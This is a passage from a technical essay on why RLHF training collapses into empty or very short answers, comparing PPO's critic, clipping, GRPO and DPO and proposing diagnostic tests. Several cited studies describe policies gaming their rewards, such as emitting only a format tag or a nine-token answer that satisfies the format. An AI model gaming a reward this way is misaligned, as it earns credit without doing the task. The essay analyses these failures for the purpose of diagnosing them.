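*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* compared a critic copied from the reward model with one copied from the supervised model and given a new output layer, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. The two converged to similar results and differed only in their stability early on. Zheng, Dou and colleagues also found that training the critic in advance made PPO steadier, and they recommend doing this instead of gradually raising the learning rate. The critic's starting point therefore seems to matter less in preference training than in long reasoning, as the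 arithmetic for short answers predicts.

### A sudden collapse with a rising critic loss

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe problems with the critic in preference training itself. They studied the abilities that language models lose during RLHF, and they describe their PPO tuning in an appendix. They used the TRL library to train OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

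In the failed runs, the model suddenly refused to answer or replied with incomplete sentences. Answers became shorter on average, and the reward dropped sharply. Lin and colleagues don't specify whether the refusals were written out or empty, so this isn't a confirmed case of EOS collapse. But the incomplete sentences suggest that the model was producing EOS too early, since answers cut off by the length limit would have been long.

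Across more than 20 runs, Lin and colleagues found that the final reward rose as they lowered the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.3 to 0.05. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. A smaller β also reduces the lead that an empty answer needs to be optimal, which is 13.8β, but the drop in reward makes it unlikely that these policies had found a better-scoring way to answer.

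The critic's loss increased significantly before the collapse or at the same time. The critic may have failed first and pushed the policy into the collapse. The higher loss could also be a symptom, because a policy that starts to write unusual answers earns rewards that the critic has not learned to predict, and an answer that scores 5 below the prediction has a squared error of 25. Lin and colleagues tried raising the critic's learning rate, lowering it, and changing it every ten batches. None of these made training noticeably more stable or raised the final reward.

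Restarting worked better. Lin and colleagues saved the model at every iteration, and after a collapse they returned to the version from three iterations earlier. They also replaced the critic with a new one and trained it for one iteration before they resumed training the policy. This led to a much higher reward, although they don't give a figure, and training still tended to collapse again after 10 to 20 iterations.

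The recovery can't be attributed to the critic alone, because a restart also restores an older policy and draws new samples. A restart that kept the old critic would have separated the critic's effect from the other two. The repeated collapses suggest that the cause of the first was still present.

### How the updates can concentrate on EOS

When PPO lowers the probability of a sampled token, the lost probability goes to the other tokens. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that already likely tokens gain much more than unlikely ones.

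Two other papers prove closely related results. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) shows that when a policy has a few dominant choices, most of the probability lost by one goes to the other dominant choices. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) shows that strengthening a negative update never spreads the unsampled tokens' probability more evenly.

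At the end of a sentence, the policy might give "The" a probability of 40%, EOS 30% and 300 other tokens 0.1% each. If it samples "The" and the advantage is negative, an update that lowers "The" from 40% to 35% raises EOS from 30% to 34%, while the 300 other tokens together rise only from 30% to 31%. EOS keeps gaining probability if the policy keeps sampling continuations that score badly.

This process can't start a collapse at the first token of a healthy model's answer. An EOS with a probability of one in a million gains almost nothing there, because the probability goes to other likely opening words. The process could speed up a collapse once something else has made EOS one of the most likely tokens.

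Wang and colleagues also describe a feedback loop, which they call recursive space contraction. As good alternatives become less likely, the policy samples them less often, so fewer updates can raise their probability again. They derive this for mathematical reasoning, but it would apply to EOS too. If the probability of EOS as the first token is 99%, a batch of 512 answers contains about five that aren't empty. At 99.99%, a non-empty answer appears about once every 20 batches.

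The average update that could reverse the collapse also weakens. For an EOS probability of $p$, its strength is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it is 25 times weaker at 99% than at 50%, and 2,500 times weaker at 99.99%. The critic also learns to predict the score of an empty answer, so EOS gets an advantage near 0 and PPO stops lowering its probability. A rare full answer with a good score would still get a large positive advantage, so recovery is possible, but it may take longer than the training run.

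Experiments don't show that negative advantages usually lead to EOS. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained separately with only positive and only negative updates on Countdown, a number puzzle, and the negative updates made the answers longer. A failed answer normally ends with an EOS that the policy sampled, so a negative update makes that EOS less likely, along with the other tokens in the answer. The update makes EOS more likely only at positions where the policy sampled a different token.

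*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones during almost all of a GRPO run that trained a model to use search. The model's output collapsed into a mixture of letters and symbols, and then into repeated words. Negative updates can therefore accompany a collapse without favouring EOS, so explaining an EOS collapse by negative updates also requires showing why EOS was already likely.

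### Clipping, repeated passes and stale samples

PPO's clip should limit how far a faulty critic can push the policy in a single batch, but more passes over the batch let the policy move further. Huang and colleagues made four passes. Lin and colleagues found that two worked best. They also found training unstable with batches of 128 or 2,048 answers, and settled on 512.

The clip doesn't set a firm limit, even within a batch, because updates on other tokens change the same weights and can move a clipped token's probability further. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) studied an extreme form of this problem in Atari games and simulated robots. The network's last hidden layer gradually lost its ability to distinguish situations, and extra passes over each batch sped this up. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robotics tasks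 despite the clip.

In one game that Moalla and colleagues examined closely, the critic's representation was still varied when the policy failed, so the critic wasn't driving the collapse. The updates can therefore ruin a policy without a faulty critic. However, the collapsed policy chose almost at random in every situation, which in this respect is the opposite of EOS collapse. The networks also lacked the normalisation layers that language models have, so it is uncertain whether the same failure occurs in RLHF.

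Samples become stale when the policy has changed a lot since it generated them. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) tested this with GRPO by using each set of answers for 1,024 updates, rather than the typical four or so. With the usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, the model stopped improving early. With a range of 0 to 5, it learned quickly and then collapsed.

Before the collapse, tokens from low-scoring answers had become far less likely than when the policy wrote them. Tian and colleagues first excluded from the updates the tokens whose probability had fallen below a ten-thousandth of its original value, but the model still collapsed. Excluding the tokens that came after them prevented the collapse. The clip depends only on each token's own ratio, so it allows large updates on text that follows an opening the current policy would almost never write. They solved this by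 discarding any low-scoring answer that contained a token whose probability had fallen that far.

Staleness is unlikely to be the main cause of EOS collapse in preference training. Huang and colleagues made only four updates per batch. The first token of an answer follows just the prompt, so staleness could affect that token only indirectly, through the shared weights.

Zheng and colleagues tested how stale samples affect PPO by measuring every probability ratio against the original model, as if the samples were never refreshed. The effect was milder than they expected, with fluctuations only late in training. Combined with a KL penalty, this setting made PPO more stable but lowered the final quality.

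A tighter clip doesn't reliably prevent collapse either. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) tightened the clip to suppress extreme updates on tokens with negative advantages, and training still collapsed. Limiting the updates on unlikely tokens raised the entropy, whereas EOS collapse lowers it.

The learning rate affects how quickly these errors build up. Lin and colleagues found 0.000001 the best compromise between progress and stability, Huang and colleagues succeeded with three times that rate, and Zheng and colleagues used half of it. Lowering the policy's rate while keeping the critic's the same gives the critic more batches to correct its errors before the policy has moved far. This can't help if the critic's error persists, which may be why a lower rate only delayed the failure in the *Unstable PPO training* post.

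### Limiting how far the policy can move

No single setting reliably prevents collapse, so some researchers constrain the policy in several ways at once. Zheng and colleagues developed PPO-max to prevent the pattern collapse described earlier. During that collapse, the reward rose and the training loss looked normal. Answer length, the KL divergence and perplexity (how unpredictable the policy finds its own text) were better warning signs.

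PPO-max normalises the rewards using their past mean and spread, and clips extreme values. It adds a KL penalty to each token and pretrains the critic. It also clips the critic's updates and the overall size of each weight change, keeps only a small store of past samples, and mixes in ordinary language-model training to preserve the model's general abilities.

Clipping rewards or advantages kept training stable for a while, but only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus did so over long runs. Zheng and colleagues prefer the KL penalty because the entropy bonus was very sensitive to its settings. PPO-max remained stable for 10,000 steps, but it was designed for a failure that makes answers longer, so this result doesn't establish that it would prevent empty ones.

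*Escaping Policy Contraction* introduces Contraction-Aware PPO, which makes variety an explicit goal. Each update combines the gradients for reward, entropy and KL divergence, and a controller steers the policy towards a target entropy per token. In tests on three preference datasets with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, its win rate was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than PPO's. The share of the supervised model's answers that kept a non-negligible probability was also 0.2 to 0.3 higher.

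An entropy target directly opposes EOS collapse, since a policy that is certain of EOS has an entropy near 0. But the target doesn't correct the critic. If the advantages still favoured early endings, the policy could meet the target by varying a few words and then stopping.

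## Where the explanations disagree, and whether PPO itself is at fault

The three explanations imply different changes in reward during a collapse. If the reward model is at fault, an empty answer scores higher than the policy's typical answers, so the true total reward (the score minus a correctly computed KL penalty) rises as more answers become empty. The collapse should also occur with any other algorithm that trains on the policy's own answers, as long as some of those answers are empty.

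If the training code is at fault, the logged reward rises while the true total falls or stays flat. In the earlier padding example, the code wrongly adds a bonus of 6.0 to an empty answer. The collapse should disappear when the sampler and the KL penalty use the same probabilities and the code excludes padding.

If the critic is causing the collapse, the logged reward and the true total both fall. PPO keeps reinforcing EOS because the critic predicts a reward even lower than the one the empty answer earns. The collapse should stop if the developer replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward of several sampled answers.

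The missing-EOS penalty doesn't fit neatly into this division. If the policy rarely finishes its answers, a large penalty can make empty answers score higher than real attempts. The true total reward then rises as empty answers become more common, and the code is working as the developer intended. Averaging sampled rewards wouldn't help, because most of the sampled answers would incur the penalty too. In diagnosing a collapse, such a penalty counts as part of the reward, even if the reward model ranks answers sensibly.

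Causes can also combine. A critic that underestimates returns might make the policy stop early often enough to produce empty answers. If the reward model overrates those answers, the reward would then sustain the collapse on its own. In that case, removing the critic would help only if training restarted from an early checkpoint.

### Tests for a failing run

The first three tests in this table need only saved answers and checkpoints. The others need new training runs.

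| Step | Test | Result that identifies a cause | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the supervised model on the same prompts | Just as many empty answers: the fault predates PPO | None known for a PPO collapse |
| 2 | Score each prompt followed directly by EOS | Empty answers beat the average real answer: the reward | Zhao and colleagues, on judges of correctness |
| 3 | Recompute the rewards of saved answers with separate code | The totals differ: the code | None known |
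| 4 | Retrain with unrestricted sampling | No collapse: the code | None known, though Hugging Face recommends this setting |
| 5 | Retrain with average sampled rewards in place of the critic | No collapse: the critic | He and colleagues compared PPO with RLOO, but not on a collapsed run |
| 6 | Retrain with fewer passes per batch or a lower learning rate | No collapse: the size of the updates | Lin and colleagues varied both, without isolating the cause |

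Nobody appears to have published the whole sequence of tests for a policy that emitted only EOS. The second test is the most obvious gap, since it needs no training and many preference reward models are public.

A single retraining run can mislead because some collapses depend on the random seed, as when two of the four runs with Huang and colleagues' smallest model failed. The developer should therefore also repeat the original settings from the same checkpoint. If all four runs with the critic collapse and all four without it survive, chance alone would produce that split about 1.4% of the time. If only two of the four runs with the critic collapse and all four without it survive, the figure is 21%, which is too high to rule out chance.

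Low entropy alone is not a reason to start these tests. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), cited earlier by its subtitle *What Broke & Why*, describes a mathematics run that Verma stopped around step 50 because its entropy had fallen too far. After Verma resumed the run, its validation score rose from 0.59 at step 50 to 0.65 at step 70. The policy had become more certain because it was improving. A falling answer length and a falling validation score are better reasons to stop a run.

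### How training works without a critic

Step 5 relies on algorithms that have no critic. The simplest is REINFORCE, which changes the policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the total reward for an answer and $b$ is a baseline, a number that doesn't depend on that answer. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the change in the model's weights that makes the chosen token more likely. The update makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's reward is above the baseline, and less likely if it is below. In RLOO, the baseline is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

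GRPO samples a group of $K$ answers to each prompt and gives every token in answer $k$ the advantage

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. It then applies PPO's clipped objective, so switching from PPO to GRPO removes the critic but keeps the clip.

Suppose a group contains seven full answers that score 2 and an empty one that scores −1, with negligible KL penalties. The mean is 1.63 and the standard deviation is 0.99, so the empty answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each full answer gets 0.38, and GRPO makes an opening EOS less likely. Under PPO, a critic that predicted −5 throughout would give the empty answer an advantage of 4, but the first word of a 30-token answer only about 1.6. This can't happen with a group average, because an empty answer has a positive advantage only if its reward is above the group's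 average.

GRPO is an imperfect test of whether the critic causes the collapse, because its original version also divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length. The single token of an empty answer therefore counts 30 times as much as the first token of a 30-token answer. This helps GRPO suppress empty answers that score poorly, but it would also reinforce high-scoring ones faster. Removing the division would help isolate the critic's effect.

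GRPO also has trouble recovering from a collapse. When the first token is EOS with 99% probability, all eight answers in a group are empty 92% of the time. These empty answers earn the same reward, so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update. A GRPO run that replaces PPO should therefore start from a checkpoint that still writes normal answers.

### Short answers without a critic

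Answer length has collapsed in training without a critic. In the published cases, however, the rewards came from rules, software tests or lists of criteria rather than preferences, and none of the studies reports answers consisting only of EOS. These cases can show whether length collapse requires a critic, but not how a preference reward model scores an empty answer.

The clearest case is a model that stopped reasoning and whose outputs settled at nine tokens. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a research goal and two ideas, then choose which idea had performed better on a benchmark. Training used DAPO with four answers per prompt and a KL coefficient of only 0.00001. The reward was 3 for a correct choice and −3 for a wrong one. The "think"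 tag and the answer label each added 0.5 if present and subtracted 0.5 if missing.

After about 23,000 steps, the answers suddenly became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. The length then fell to nine tokens, just enough to satisfy the format and state a choice, and stayed there, while the reward returned to roughly its earlier level.

The recovery fits the reward explanation, since the short answers earned about as much reward as the long ones had. The accuracy figures also suggest that the reward did little to encourage reasoning. The model trained directly with DAPO chose correctly on 72.7% of the test pairs, compared with 71.4% for a version that first learned from examples of written reasoning and kept its reasoning during DAPO.

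But the reward can't explain the spike in length and the drop in reward that came first. Unstable updates may have disrupted the old behaviour, and the policy may then have found a simpler way to earn the same reward. An empty answer would have earned −4, the lowest possible total, which may be why the collapse stopped at nine tokens.

Mule and colleagues then penalised answers shorter than 600 characters and raised the KL coefficient to 0.0001, which led the model to repeat three or four sentences before its choice. Fine-tuning the model on about 170 reasoning examples before DAPO training worked better. The same fine-tuning helped only partly with Dr. GRPO, a variant that corrects GRPO's length bias. The reasoning shrank to superficial claims, such as saying that one idea was more recent even when the descriptions contained no dates.

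A second study shows that the updates can determine whether a policy learns such a shortcut. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,616 mathematics problems with images. They sampled eight answers per problem and used no KL penalty against the reference model. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, with a separate reward for using the required format.

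The simplest variant, PG, works much like REINFORCE with the group average as its baseline, and its loss doesn't use PPO's probability ratio. PGD adds a penalty for drifting away from the policy that generated the answers, CPG adds clipping, and CPGD, the proposed method, adds both. The overall score in the table is the average of six benchmark results, each divided by the model's result before training.

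| Model | Clip | Drift penalty | Overall score | MMK12 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 1.00 | 53.6% | 20.2% |
| PG | No | No | 0.89 | 65.9% | 8.0% |
| PGD | No | Yes | 0.86 | 67.3% | 7.5% |
| CPG | Yes | No | 1.11 | 66.2% | 20.8% |
| CPGD | Yes | Yes | 1.11 | 65.3% | 21.4% |

With PG and PGD, answers collapsed to short, trivial outputs, such as an opening "think" tag and little else, which exploited the format reward. CPG and CPGD had the same reward and also lacked the probability ratio, but clipping kept their answers from collapsing, even though it affected only about 1% of the ratios. Liu and colleagues suspect that the unclipped updates were too aggressive.

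PG and PGD did as well as the clipped variants on MMK12, which has multiple-choice questions similar to the training problems, but fell far below the untrained model on OlympiadBench, which has much harder problems. A model that emitted only a tag would score close to 0 on both, so the tested versions must still have given answers. They had trained for five episodes, half as long as the runs used to study the collapse. Their scores are consistent with a model that had stopped reasoning but could still pick an option.

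Baselines mattered in this study even without a critic. When Liu and colleagues used the raw reward as the advantage, without subtracting the group average, the overall score dropped to 0.85 and OlympiadBench accuracy to 3.5%. A developer who removes a critic therefore needs a good baseline to replace it. Without one, training could fail in a new way, and the critic could wrongly seem not to have caused the original failure.

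Verma's code-editing run, from July 2026 or earlier, is harder to interpret. Its outputs were about four tokens long. The run used ordinary GRPO, without a KL penalty or entropy bonus, to train all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 software bugs. The model ran commands in an isolated environment and received a reward of 1 if the final code passed the tests and 0 otherwise.

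Task difficulty, which Verma blames, can't be the whole explanation. If every answer in a group earns 0, every advantage is also 0, so failure alone doesn't push the policy towards short outputs. The drift must have come from the few groups that contained a success, and it isn't clear why those groups made the outputs shorter.

Changing the updates did stop the immediate collapse, though entropy oscillated in the new run. Verma had added a KL penalty and Clip-Cov, a method that excludes from the update some of the tokens that would reduce entropy most. Because Verma made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which one helped.

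Later versions added partial rewards, a different way of averaging the loss over tokens, and more training examples. One version, with a constant learning rate, collapsed again between steps 18 and 22. The last version lowered the learning rate gradually and remained stable to step 146. The stable updates kept its answers at full length, but the model still didn't learn to fix more bugs, because only about 5% of its attempts passed any test and this gave it too little signal to learn from.

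The audio-reasoning study is the weakest of the four cases, because it describes how to avoid a collapse in length and doesn't report answers that shrank to nothing. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to answer questions about recordings. The reward combined correctness, format and a rubric score from another model, which judged the reasoning against criteria for each question. It also included the length term

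$$\delta\left(1-\frac{|o|}{L}\right)$$

where $|o|$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L$ is a reference length and $\delta$ is a weight. An empty reasoning trace gets the full $\delta$, so this term taken alone rewards a collapse.

With the preferred settings, the rubric score has a weight of 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.15. Reasoning that adds half the reference length lowers the reward by 0.075, so it increases the total reward only if it raises the rubric score by more than 0.15 or makes a correct answer sufficiently more likely. Yu and colleagues report that this balance produced a stable length and avoided "degenerate collapse". When they raised $\delta$ to 0.20, the reasoning became too compressed and accuracy on the MMAU benchmark fell from 78.0% to 77.2%. This was a modest loss rather than a collapse, and accuracy was still higher than the 75.2% of ordinary GRPO.

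These studies rule out the critic as a necessary cause of very short answers. They also suggest why answers can collapse in length without being reduced to EOS alone. The research-idea model needed nine tokens to earn its reward, and the mathematics model could earn its format reward with a tag. Such rewards create no incentive to remove the remaining tokens. Explaining EOS collapse in the same way would require finding a preference reward model that also scores the empty answer well.

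### The argument for replacing PPO

Some researchers consider PPO too fragile for preference training and prefer a simpler method, partly because the policy and the critic depend on each other. The critic has to predict the rewards of a policy that keeps changing, and its errors affect the next update to that policy.

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) give this explanation for their difficulties with PPO in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's dataset of about 161,000 conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tried three established codebases, including TRL, and more than 20 combinations of settings, but found PPO unstable on this dataset.

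This is good evidence that PPO can be hard to tune, since a bug in one codebase wouldn't explain trouble in all three. It is weak evidence about EOS collapse, because "unstable" could describe anything from an erratic reward to unusable text. Han and colleagues also don't claim that every setting failed, since they compare their method with the best PPO run they obtained. Lin and colleagues, who also trained on helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, found settings that raised the reward before their runs collapsed.

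PPO did work for Han and colleagues on another task, summarization, though not as well as their own method. GPT-4 judged the summaries and preferred their method's to PPO's in 60.1% of comparisons. When the reward was for conciseness, PPO earned a higher reward than their method, but GPT-4 still preferred their method's summaries 56.2% of the time. This suggests that the reward was flawed, which a more stable algorithm would not fix.

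Value Augmented Sampling avoids the circular dependence by never changing the language model. Han and colleagues first generate answers with the frozen model, score them and train a separate value model on the results. When the language model later writes an answer, the value model predicts the reward $V$ after each of the most likely next tokens. The method multiplies each of these tokens' probabilities by $e^{\beta V}$, where $\beta$ here controls how strongly the value model steers the text. It gives all other tokens the average of the predicted values, so an opening EOS outside the top choices doesn't benefit from a high predicted value of its own.

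The results support the claim that accurate predictions matter. When Han and colleagues increased the value model's training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, its mean squared error fell from 0.85 to 0.68 and the reward of the resulting answers rose from 0.29 to 0.41. But the experiment doesn't show that the moving policy caused PPO's instability, because the new method also removes the policy updates. A fairer test would have trained PPO's policy with a critic that received enough extra training to keep up with the policy's changes.

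### What DPO avoids

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, removes more of the possible causes. It uses the formula for the optimal policy from the reward section. Solving that formula for the score gives

$$R_\phi(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts the remaining difference into the reward model's loss and trains the policy directly:

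$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The policy learns to raise the relative probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$. It doesn't generate answers during training, so it can't sample an empty answer and reinforce it. Training also has no sampler that could block EOS, no length limit that would call for a missing-EOS penalty, no critic, and no separate reward model that has to score unfamiliar text.

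In DPO, the preferred and rejected answers' effects on the EOS logit at the first position cancel exactly if neither answer is empty. Training on the preferred answer lowers that logit in proportion to the probability of EOS, and training against the rejected answer raises it by the same amount. The probability of EOS can still change slightly because the logits of other words change. For example, the preferred answer's first word might have a probability of 10% and the rejected answer's 60%. If an update raises the preferred word's logit by 1 and lowers the rejected word's by 1, an EOS probability of one in a million rises to about 1.3 in a million.

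This is reassuring, but DPO could still collapse to empty answers. The same weights control every position, so teaching the model to end preferred answers might affect its first token too. DPO also learns only from its training pairs, none of which contains an empty answer, so nothing directly teaches the policy that an empty answer is bad. Avoiding PPO didn't prevent collapse in the *ECHO* experiment, where a model trained on ranked lists of answers converged on a single unlikely token.

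DPO's lack of sampling is also a disadvantage, because training can't uncover good answers missing from the dataset or reveal the current policy's mistakes unless the developer generates new answers and collects new preferences between rounds. PPO can do both because it samples from the current policy during training.

### The argument for careful PPO

The Tulu team's study *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives the main evidence that PPO is worth the extra effort. When the team trained the same starting model on the same preference data with both algorithms, PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% on mathematics and 1.2% on general tasks. Better preference data had a larger effect, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%.

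These results show that PPO can train reliably enough to beat DPO, but the margin is small and may depend on choices such as making a single pass through the data and setting λ = 1. A developer who uses PPO with different settings may not get the same stability.

The team's longer runs occasionally collapsed completely, and a method that works for one pass through the data but sometimes fails in the next has a narrow margin for error. But developers can handle this by saving checkpoints, testing them regularly and stopping early. Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs, which made more than eight passes through the posts, also show that collapse after the first pass isn't inevitable.

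### What newer comparisons add

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. PPO lost to RLOO in the Direct Advantage Regression experiments, but Value-Calibrated PPO, which corrects the critic, beat GRPO in long mathematical reasoning. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* reports that PPO has an advantage with small batches. A plausible reason is that a group average needs several answers to each prompt, whereas a good critic can use what it has learned from other prompts.

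Liu and colleagues found that removing the critic didn't reliably stabilize training. In their ten-episode runs, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ (REINFORCE with PPO's clip) all had erratic probability ratios and collapsed partway through. After five episodes, their overall scores were 1.06, 1.01 and 0.96, compared with 1.00 for the untrained model. None of the three runs used a KL penalty against the reference model, so they aren't typical of preference training.

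They propose that the cause is a weakness in PPO's objective that these algorithms share. The clip doesn't limit an update when a token has a negative advantage but its probability has already risen. If other updates have made such a token ten times as likely as before, the update against it is ten times as strong as it would be if the probability hadn't changed, so one bad answer can dominate a batch.

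GRPO remained stable when Liu and colleagues capped the ratio at 3 for negative advantages, and also when they added a penalty for drifting from the policy that wrote the answers. PPO can use the same remedies. The instability in these experiments therefore comes from part of PPO, but developers can fix it without replacing PPO, and switching to GRPO alone doesn't remove it.

Verma saw another failure that depended on the ratio, this time in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Ordinary GRPO reached a maximum training reward of −0.95, while GSPO, which calculates one ratio for the whole answer, reached 0.62. Small changes in which parts the model used could make the ratio for a single token jump, and averaging over the answer reduced these jumps. Neither run had a critic, so the choice between PPO and GRPO doesn't explain the difference.

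The evidence therefore doesn't support blaming PPO as a whole for EOS collapse. PPO's critic adds a cause that GRPO and REINFORCE don't have, but GRPO shares the weakness in PPO's clipping. A reward that favours empty answers, or code that creates a false bonus for them, can cause collapse in any algorithm that trains a model on its own samples. DPO avoids most of these causes and is a sensible choice when a developer has good preference pairs and mainly wants a working model. Switching to DPO is a poor way to find the cause of a collapse, though, because it removes the sampler, the critic and the separate reward model at the same time.
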